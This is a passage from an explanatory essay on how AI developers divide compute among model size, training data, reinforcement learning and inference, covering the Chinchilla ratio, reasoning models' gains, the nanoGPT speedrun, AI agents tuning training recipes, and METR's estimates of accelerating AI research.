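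That example uses DeepMind's original coefficients. With the corrected ones, the 13-billion-parameter model needs only 260 billion training tokens, so serving makes up more of its total compute, and switching to 7 billion parameters saves 28% of that total. The best size is about 6 billion parameters, with around 120 tokens per parameter, but the 7-billion-parameter model needs only 2% more total compute. A developer can therefore misjudge future demand somewhat without wasting much compute. A developer who ignores serving and builds the 13-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 times as much compute as the best choice.

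Minimizing cost in dollars rather than compute favors a smaller model trained on far more data. A model generates its answer one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's capacity for arithmetic idle. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips use 50% of that capacity in training and 1% when generating text. They consider a model that matches the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and serves 5 trillion tokens. The version that uses the least compute has 16.4 billion parameters and about 200 training tokens per parameter. The cheapest version has 8.6 billion parameters and about 1,400 training tokens per parameter, and it costs 58% less than the Chinchilla-style model. The saving would be smaller for a company that keeps its chips busier by answering many users at once.

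These calculations assume that small models keep learning from very long training. To check this, the team trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters. The loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest model (150 million parameters) and at up to 1,000 in some larger ones. However, formulas fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated how much the extra text would help, so long training probably saves somewhat less than the examples above suggest.

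### From Llama to the present

Meta's first Llama models made this trade-off an explicit goal. *LLaMA* (2023) describes the preferred model at a given level of performance as the one that is fastest to run, even if a larger one would be cheaper to train. Later versions went further:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 140 |
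| Llama 2, 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens would match Llama 3 8B's loss with 5.5 times less training compute, but it would need about four times as much compute per token to run. Counting operations alone, Llama 3 8B makes up for its extra training compute after serving about 11 trillion tokens. If generating text uses chips as inefficiently as Sardana and colleagues assume, about 230 billion generated tokens are enough. They note that demand for popular models could reach billions of tokens a day by 2022, so a successful model could generate that many within months. The break-even point would come later if the last several trillion training tokens helped less than the formula predicts, which is likely at such an extreme ratio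 of tokens to parameters. Since Meta publishes the parameters of its Llama models, much of the saving goes to other people who run them.

Very long training is now normal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, November 2026) compiles the size and amount of training data of 257 base models, meaning models before they are tuned for particular uses. The first two columns below give the medians for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The last two apply the corrected formula to those medians, assuming that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio for training alone.

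| Size of model | Median tokens per parameter | Times too small, for training alone | Training compute needed, relative to the best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 billion | 6,800 | 18 | 13 times |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 7 | 3.6 times |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 | 3 | 1.6 times |

The 13 is a rough figure because it extrapolates the formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the median was 1,640 training tokens per active parameter. The data cover only models whose developers publish both parameter and training token counts, so they may not represent the leading private models.

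### When a departure from the ratio is a mistake

Few developers of today's small models aim only for the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Judged by that goal alone, the models have much room for improvement. Using the same compute to retrain the median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio would improve its loss as much as multiplying its training compute by 3.6. But the new model would also cost seven times as much per token to serve. The developer would be paying for the better model with a larger serving budget, so the improvement wouldn't meet the definition of a corrected misallocation.

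Gopher was too large for its training budget. Such a model wastes compute in training and again each time somebody uses it, so no plausible amount of serving could justify Gopher's size. A model that is too small for its training budget might still be right for its use, depending on how many tokens it will serve, what each one costs, and how people will use it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) finds that drawing many answers from a model for each question favors even smaller models with even longer training.

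Some of today's long training may still be habit. At typical sizes such as 0.5, 4 and 30 billion parameters, the medians in the table imply about 3.4, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion training tokens. The models differ 60-fold in size but less than twofold in training data. Developers would produce this pattern if they trained every model in a family on roughly the same text, much as earlier developers settled on 300 billion tokens after GPT-3. If so, some of these models are probably the wrong size for how much they are used. Outsiders can't tell which ones from the ratio of tokens to parameters alone, because developers rarely publish how many tokens they serve with each model.

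## Moving compute from training to answering: reasoning models

Developers who serve a model to millions of people want each answer to cost little, which is one reason they train small models for so long. But more inference compute, the compute a trained model uses to answer, can improve its answers. Developers have relied on this for much of their progress since late 2024, and it is the strongest candidate for a reallocation of compute that abruptly raised AI capability.

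### How extra compute improves an answer

A language model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token, however hard the question is. If it has to give the result of a long calculation immediately, it must do all the work in the operations for one token. Letting it write out intermediate steps removes this limit, because it can read its earlier tokens and build on them. If it writes a thousand tokens of working, it uses about a thousand times as much compute before it answers.

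Repeated attempts are cruder. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one correct answer, and 60 attempts give 95%. Something still has to pick out the correct answer. For computer code or formal proofs, a program can do that. For other problems, a common substitute is to take the most frequent answer, which fails when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

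Search is more selective. A program extends several partial solutions, scores them, and uses more compute on the most promising ones, as chess programs do with moves.

These methods can replace training compute because a model that makes worse guesses can compensate by examining more of them. When each attempt has a small chance of success, halving that chance roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, but no number of attempts helps if the chance is zero.

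In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones measured how much extra search could make up for less training in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained programs modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. A program trained with a tenth of the compute could play equally well if it searched about 15 times more on each move. Training happens once, but search happens on every move, so this trade suits a program that will play a few important games better than one that will play millions.

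Charlie Snell and colleagues tried something similar with a language model in 2024, on competition mathematics. On problems the model sometimes solved unaided, extra inference compute could make it outperform a model 14 times larger for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, using the compute for more pretraining (the main training run on text) worked better. The researchers had also trained the model to revise its answers and another model to score them, so they weren't only giving an existing model more inference compute.

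Both experiments took the training recipe as given. Roberts and colleagues asked in April 2026 how developers should pretrain a model if they plan to draw many answers from it. They added a term to the Chinchilla formula for the number of attempts k:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β + G/k^γ.

With a fixed inference budget, k is inversely proportional to N. For the cost of one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten attempts. At the best size for a fixed training budget,

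α × a/N^α = β × b/D^β + γ × G/k^γ.

The last term is new, and it makes the best model smaller and its training longer. The team fitted this formula to 106 models, and a second formula that predicts accuracy directly led to the same conclusion. Some very small models that they then trained for very long beat the Chinchilla-style models at equal inference budgets. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the score counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect checker.

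### The arrival of o1

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Its developers combined long written reasoning with reinforcement learning (RL). In this type of RL, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts. Because nobody has to supply a worked solution, the model can learn any method that leads to right answers, including long ones in which it checks and corrects its own work.

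OpenAI published two charts with the release of o1, one for RL compute and one for inference compute. On both, accuracy in a mathematics competition rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of compute. OpenAI followed o1 with o3, and other companies soon released their own reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was especially useful to outside researchers because users could turn off its long reasoning or limit its length.

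The change also affected how developers divided their training budgets. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training (the training after pretraining) with a smaller model, according to a September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

### A gain of about ten times

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the improvement in August 2025, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to calculate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, which they assumed was its base model. The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

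They repeated this with two mathematics tests, several other OpenAI models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assumed was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

The best guess, a tenfold gain, is worth about eight and a half months of progress on the capability scale that combines 38 benchmarks. That is more than any correction of model size or settings so far, but less than the 26-fold gain, or one year of progress, that would count as a sudden jump. A sudden jump is still possible, because the upper end of the range, a 100-fold gain, would be worth about 17 months.

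The tests also favored the reasoning models, because mathematics and science questions have answers that a program can check, which suits RL. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. Two benchmarks with very little improvement involved writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken. A gain averaged over everything people use AI for would be smaller than 10.

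One bias instead makes the estimate too low. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute, and an ordinary model would need more compute to match o1 than the curve implies. Given this bias, the scarcity of data, and the guesswork about which model each reasoning model was built from, the figure of 10 is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

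### Better training or longer answers

Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of the new training from that of the extra tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with long reasoning switched off, and this improvement made up about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale of compute. If the total gain was equivalent to 10 times more compute, the new training and the longer reasoning each contributed a factor of about 3.2.

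However, even with long reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the "training" half of the gain came from extra inference compute. The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this with the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and extended it back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that length is the gain from better training, and the rest of the gain came from writing more tokens.

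| Test | Total gain | Better training, equal length | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 34 points | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24 points | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 49 points | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. The analysis covers only one pair of models from one company, and a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%. When Ord used S-shaped curves instead, RL training still accounted for much the smaller part of the gain. That part would be smaller still if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's underlying model was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for some unrelated reason.

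Making answers thirty times longer takes a lot of compute. Suppose a company uses equal amounts of compute for training and for answering. With ten times more pretraining compute, the best model would be about 3.2 times larger, so answering would take 3.2 times as much compute. A reasoning model might instead need 20% more compute for training and 30 times as much for each long answer. Reasoning would then take less compute for the same improvement only if fewer than about two in five answers used it. Ord notes that the major companies were already starting to spend more on answering than on training, which lowers that break-even share.

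Still, rising costs don't prove that later gains came from the same source. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now do bigger tasks, which take more tokens just as they take a person more hours. On this view, we should track the AI's cost as a fraction of the cost of a human doing the same task. Redwood's charts use invented data for illustration, but a LessWrong analysis, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, estimates the fraction at roughly 3% for tasks that leading models complete half the time, and finds no increase as models improved. That fits with Ord's result. Longer reasoning could explain most of the first step to reasoning models and much less of what followed.

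### Whether older models could have done the same

Ord compares the old model with short answers, the new model with short answers and the new model with long answers. Telling a reallocation from a new method would also require testing the old model with 30 times the inference compute. If that had raised its score on MATH level 5 by the same 28 points that Ord attributes to longer answers, developers had been leaving a large improvement unused. If it had not raised the score, the whole 34-point gain, including those 28 points, depended on the new training.

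OpenAI's launch figures for o1 nearly fill this gap. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in a single attempt and 13.4% when the most common of 64 answers was used. o1 scored 74.4% in a single attempt. On GPQA Diamond, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%, compared with 77.3% for o1. Anyone with access to GPT-4o could therefore have gotten about a sixteenth of o1's improvement on AIME, and a fifth of it on GPQA, by using more compute for inference.

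Voting is a weak way to use 64 answers, and a better method would have got more out of the old model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Yue and others (2025) that models without RL match or exceed their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts and one correct answer is enough. If so, the models largely had the ability already, and RL made them produce the right answer first. Where a program can check the answers, as with code that has to pass tests, developers could have exploited this with older models.

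Charts of o1's performance don't establish whether it does better than brute-force sampling. Ord notes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that brute force can also produce a straight line when the compute axis is logarithmic. He guesses that o1 does better, partly because it would otherwise be odd that o1 took so long to develop.

Shen and colleagues looked for evidence inside the models, using chess because software can verify every move. They pretrained small language models on human games, showed them written-out analysis, and then applied RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move. The larger models improved steadily when given a single attempt, but with 16 attempts they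 barely improved or got slightly worse.

So RL did a bit of both, and the chess result explains why the two camps keep finding support. A move with a 2% probability is already available to someone who can run 200 attempts and has a way to check them, but not in any useful sense to someone who asks once.

If a misallocation is something the old team could have fixed by choosing a better setting, reasoning models were mainly a new method, not a corrected misallocation. Raising the limit on the length of GPT-4o's answers wouldn't have made it write useful reasoning 30 times as long. The new method did build on old ideas, since researchers had known since 2022 that writing out steps helps, and developers already used RL to make chatbots more agreeable. But they lacked a way to make the extra tokens worth generating. Once they had one, moving compute toward inference became the obvious choice.

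### Whether the trends bent

If reasoning models gave a sudden gain, it should show up in measures that cover several years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) tested four such measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three of the measures (Epoch AI's index of general capability, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), two separate lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

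The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five tries and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. But the three that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works best. Epoch AI also cautions that inference compute, RL and written reasoning all increased within the same few months, so the break doesn't show which of them mattered. The earlier analysis of 38 benchmarks even dated its change in slope to April 2024, five months before o1, although a date estimated from so few models could easily be off by that much.

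METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take skilled people. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and that the model usually finishes much faster.

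A METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

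If the seven-month trend had continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon would have been about 2.7 hours a year later, in February 2026. METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month, but the figure is approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its measurements soon afterwards. The difference is about 17 months of progress at the old rate. That is more than the one-year surplus a sudden jump requires, but it built up over a year and many releases, so it looks like an acceleration.

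Part of the apparent bend could come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with little real improvement, while rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. The best models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models, which would exaggerate growth around the time of the supposed break. This effect can't explain the rapid growth since, from under an hour to well over ten hours.

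The doubling time seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people took on the tasks and for their failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, since one plausible error shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, but checking that would require data METR hasn't released.

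How far the trend carries over to ordinary work is much less certain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's newer tests include tasks that need judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' results on that task useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

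Reasoning models also don't explain all of the recent speed of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a later acceleration, after reasoning models were already standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI doing AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the faster progress to RL, which made improvement easier without more research effort. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effect of RL from that of AI doing research with much confidence, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

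### Dividing compute among pretraining, RL and answering

RL gave developers several years' worth of growth for little additional compute because RL compute started from almost nothing. The table shows how much total training compute rises when a developer multiplies RL compute by ten and keeps pretraining compute fixed.

| RL compute beforehand, relative to pretraining | Rise in total training compute |
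|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

The first tenfold increases in RL compute add little to total compute spending, but later ones add much more. Developers moved compute into RL over several generations of models instead of all at once, so the correction could look like a faster trend. The growing expense also implies that the faster progress will end. The LessWrong post that put the growth of time horizons at ten times a year predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending. In November 2026, METR still found some capabilities improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

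The best share of training compute to spend on RL is known only for small models. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues fitted one formula to 36 pairings of pretraining and RL, then used it to find the best split at each budget. RL's best share rose with the budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. Starting RL too early on a weak model wasted compute, because better-pretrained models improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics text showed the same pattern.

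Their formula also allows a rough estimate of what too little RL costs. Suppose that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g points to the score and each tenfold increase in pretraining adds h. The best share for RL is then

g/(g + h).

A best share of 25% means that h is three times g. Giving RL only 1% of the budget would then be as bad as having 1.8 times less compute overall, and giving it 0.1% would be as bad as having 3.2 times less. The second figure is less certain because the straight-line approximation is poor when there is very little RL. Correcting these misallocations would produce gains about as large as the Chinchilla correction did. If these figures hold for large language models, the big improvement in 2024 came from getting RL to work at all, and adjusting its share afterwards helped much less.

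The advice on how long to pretrain a model depends on how many attempts it will get at each problem. Shen and colleagues found that the best length stays close to the Chinchilla ratio when a model gets one attempt after RL, while Roberts and colleagues found that it is far longer when a model gets many attempts. A laboratory that serves both uses with one model has to compromise. Both studies tested only small models.

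Researchers disagree even about how much additional compute improves performance. Ord later estimated from OpenAI's charts that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Epoch AI objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and that newer RL methods do better. Both objections are fair, and an estimate from one company's early method is weak evidence of how well RL scales in 2026.

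Laboratories also have to decide how to divide compute within RL. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) distinguishes compute used for a larger model, for generating more attempts, for learning from them and for judging them. A more detailed judge gives better feedback but uses more compute. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind paper, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) state that RL still has no guiding principle for predictable scaling. They found laws that worked in two video games, with the best model size growing roughly as C^0.44 and C^0.43, where C is compute. But in one of the games the best size did not rise steadily with compute, and they doubt that every RL task has such a law. Small experiments are therefore a less reliable guide for RL than for pretraining, and a laboratory could be dividing its RL compute badly without its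 results showing the problem.

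## Small public training races and automated tuning

Leading laboratories rarely publish their training experiments, so outsiders can't see how much of the labs' progress comes from tuning and how much from invention. Outsiders can compare the two in the nanoGPT speedrun, a small public contest to train a language model in the least time. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. The rules also fix the stream of training text but leave nearly everything else open. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) logs each record with its code and a short description.

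The contest started in May 2024 from the researcher Andrej Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. His copy took 45 minutes to train. By early 2025 the record was about 3 minutes. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lowered it from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than Karpathy's copy.

### What the records changed

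The table sorts the records down to 67.6 seconds by their short descriptions. Speedups multiply, so the shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Group | Example | Combined speedup | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New components and methods | The Muon optimizer | 7.4 times | 54% |
| Faster code | Merging several operations into one | 1.6 times | 12% |
| Settings | Smaller batches | 1.1 times | 3% |
| Newer software | Upgrades of PyTorch, the programming library | 1.1 times | 3% |
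| Several groups in one record | A tuned learning rate plus a new way to represent word positions | 2.8 times | 28% |

The sorting is rough. One record, worth a factor of 1.4, came from replacing the model's attention code with a function that PyTorch had just added. Counting it as newer software would raise that group's share to 13% and lower the share for new components to 44%. Many new components also needed new settings before they worked well, and this isn't always noted in the descriptions.

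Settings account for at most 31% of the speedup, or a factor of about 3. This upper limit is generous because it attributes the whole gain in every mixed record to settings, even though those records also contain new components and faster code.

A speedup in seconds isn't quite a compute-equivalent gain, since faster code finishes the same operations sooner. But by early 2025, when the time had fallen 15-fold, the contestants needed only 0.73 billion training tokens, nearly 14 times fewer than the 10 billion in Karpathy's run. Most of the early speedup therefore came from learning more from each token.

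### Leaps and small steps

| Record time | Number of records | Speedup | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 5 minutes | 11 | 8.9 times | 18% |
| 5 minutes to 176 seconds | 9 | 1.7 times | 6% |
| 181 to 67.6 seconds | 70 | 2.7 times | 1.4% |
| 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 1 | 1.7 times | 41% |
| 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 1 | 6.0 times | 83% |

(The small step up from 176 to 181 seconds comes from changes in the timing rules and software.)

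The contest began with large gains, went through a long stretch of tiny ones, and then had two leaps. Records that changed only settings all brought small gains. The largest of these cut training time by 5% by halving a limit on the model's output scores.

The leap to 39.9 seconds combined at least six changes, including a new set of optimizer methods, a shallower model and lower-precision arithmetic, so nobody can tell from the log how much each contributed. The cause of the last leap is clearer. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle while the H100s did the training. Brunborg used them to process 37 billion tokens of text into a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations and learns how much weight to give them.

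That one record equaled nearly two years of progress at the contest's average pace since late 2024, so within the contest it passes the one-year test for a sudden jump. The change behind it counts as a new method under the rule used here because no setting in the old code would have used the idle processors, even though they look like a misallocated resource.

It is also unclear how much the model gained in ability. On some passages that appear only one to five times in the table, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, hints lowered the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. But most of the improvement came from more ordinary phrases. Looking up likely continuations predicts repeated text well, but the contest doesn't test whether it helps with anything else.

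### nanochat and the 600-fold fall in cost

The speedrun holds hardware and data fixed, which excludes two big reasons why training has become cheaper. The savings in Karpathy's nanochat project reflect both. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that by the end of January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after three hours of training that cost $73, about 600 times less.

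Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough division of the 600:

| Source | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% |
| Faster code | 2.5 | 14% |

The hardware figure follows from an estimate that arithmetic per dollar improves by 30% a year. The other figures are closer to guesses, and Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, offers the breakdown only as a plausibility check. The large factor for data makes sense, since GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational text. Training nanochat on an open imitation of GPT-2's data would be a cheap test of that factor.

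Tuning would fall mostly under learning methods, along with Muon and architecture changes. By Byrnes's figures, tuning therefore contributed less than a factor of 5 over seven years, and probably much less.

### What AI agents find

In 2025, AI agents had trouble even repeating the speedrun's known improvements, including when they were given detailed hints. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) set 19 tasks, in each of which an agent started with the code for one record and tried to reach the next. Some versions added hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a description like a short research paper.

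A year later, agents were setting records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work for two weeks on another track of the contest. This track fixes the model and data, and contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps by changing the optimizer, its settings and the model's starting values. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

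Finding that 2% saving took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours. An average run used 1.4 chip-hours, so the better recipe saves less than two minutes of chip time per run, and it would take around 500,000 runs to save as much chip time as the search used. Such a search makes economic sense only if the gain carries over to much larger models, or if the chips would otherwise stand idle, as these would have.

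Prime Intellect also tried to separate tuning from invention. In one round, the agents could test only ideas that passed a check for novelty, and none of those ideas improved on the baseline. The agents set their records by combining and tuning methods that people had already published, including several recent variants of Muon. The agents also needed humans to intervene about 100 times, though mostly just to check on progress.

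Even the agents' tuning had gaps. When they tried an unfamiliar optimizer, they didn't always adjust its learning rate first, and Prime Intellect suspects the agents dropped some good ideas as a result. They also kept adding parts to their recipes and rarely tried removing any. One thorough round of removals and retuning saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude's final lead over the human record.

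Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on the same track, starting from 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, or 82% of the way to the human record, which had fallen to 2,600 by then. It had covered only 41% of that distance after one day, so continuing the search still helped. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of the model's ideas were new. Even the full reduction from 3,290 steps to 2,600 is a gain of only 1.27 times.

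Agents can also catch plain mistakes. In the main speedrun, an agent called Station noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the model's settings, which people had missed for months. The record credited to Station cut the time by only 1.3%, but ordinary tuning would not have found the error, because trying different values of the setting would have made no difference.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

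Evidence from inside a leading laboratory is scarcer. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed comes from eleven weeks at the company and covers only well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

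METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. That leaves better methods, data, code and tuning, but the public can't tell how much each contributed because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the published report gives no separate figures for the stages of training.

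According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions. This fits the speedrun results, where agents were much better at tuning and combining methods than at inventing them. This doesn't mean that tuning caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, because AI may also help people test their own inventions much faster.

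Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. If Anthropic is right, other developers are still missing some of these gains. The missing gains could come from corrected misallocations, new methods or both.

### A burst or a steady drain

Faster search might release a large stock of unnoticed slack in a burst. Or it might fix errors so soon after they appear that little slack ever builds up. A simple model suggests that both happen, in that order. Suppose that new chips, larger models and changed recipes create slack at a steady rate c, measured as the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain from removing it. Suppose also that developers find and remove slack at a yearly rate r, in proportion to how much there is. The stock of slack then settles at

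S = c/r.

If the slack is worth a factor of 3 in compute, doubling the speed of search eventually shrinks it to a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and gives developers a one-time gain of the same size. Searching ten times as fast would give a one-time gain of a factor of 2.7. The starting factor of 3 is only an illustration, but in this model the gain can never exceed the slack that exists when the search speeds up.

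The speedrun shows something like this on a small scale. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. Some of those gains had probably been available all along, and people found them once they started looking again. But the improvement came through a series of small records, none of which cut the time by more than 4%.

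Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a related argument about Anthropic. Progress comes from both better methods and growth in training compute, so doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute would require better methods to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labor and compute for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows as the square root of labor, so AI would have to multiply labor by 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the remaining ones take more work.

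Mowshowitz reports that METR has so far seen no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. For ordinary settings, I think steady gains are more likely than sudden ones, since developers can already automate that search and the individual gains in the speedrun were small. This may not hold for other kinds of misallocation. About 90 records were set before anyone used the idle processors for a sixfold gain, even though contestants were looking hard for savings of half a second.

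### From small races to large runs

A speedrun in early 2025 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations is nearly 40 million times larger. Some of the gains shrink well below that scale. When Jordan used the methods of October 2024 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model matched GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's earlier code. This is a gain of 2.5 times, down from at least 3.4 times on the small model, although the two comparisons use different targets. Jordan also expects some of the methods to fail at larger scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

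Many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun, but not everything Karpathy borrowed worked in nanochat. One optimizer setting had to be retuned at full size, and Karpathy concluded that tuning at small scale doesn't transfer. That is too strong as a general rule, since µTransfer and fitted laws can carry some settings across sizes, but it is fair for settings copied without such a method.

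A race with one target loss is also almost no help in finding errors that grow with scale. The 2020 rule for model size did little harm even at 10²¹ operations, about 2,000 times as many as a speedrun uses. Agents could tune the small model perfectly and still miss an error like that, unless someone had them train models at several sizes and compare the trends.

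## How much of measured progress came from reallocation

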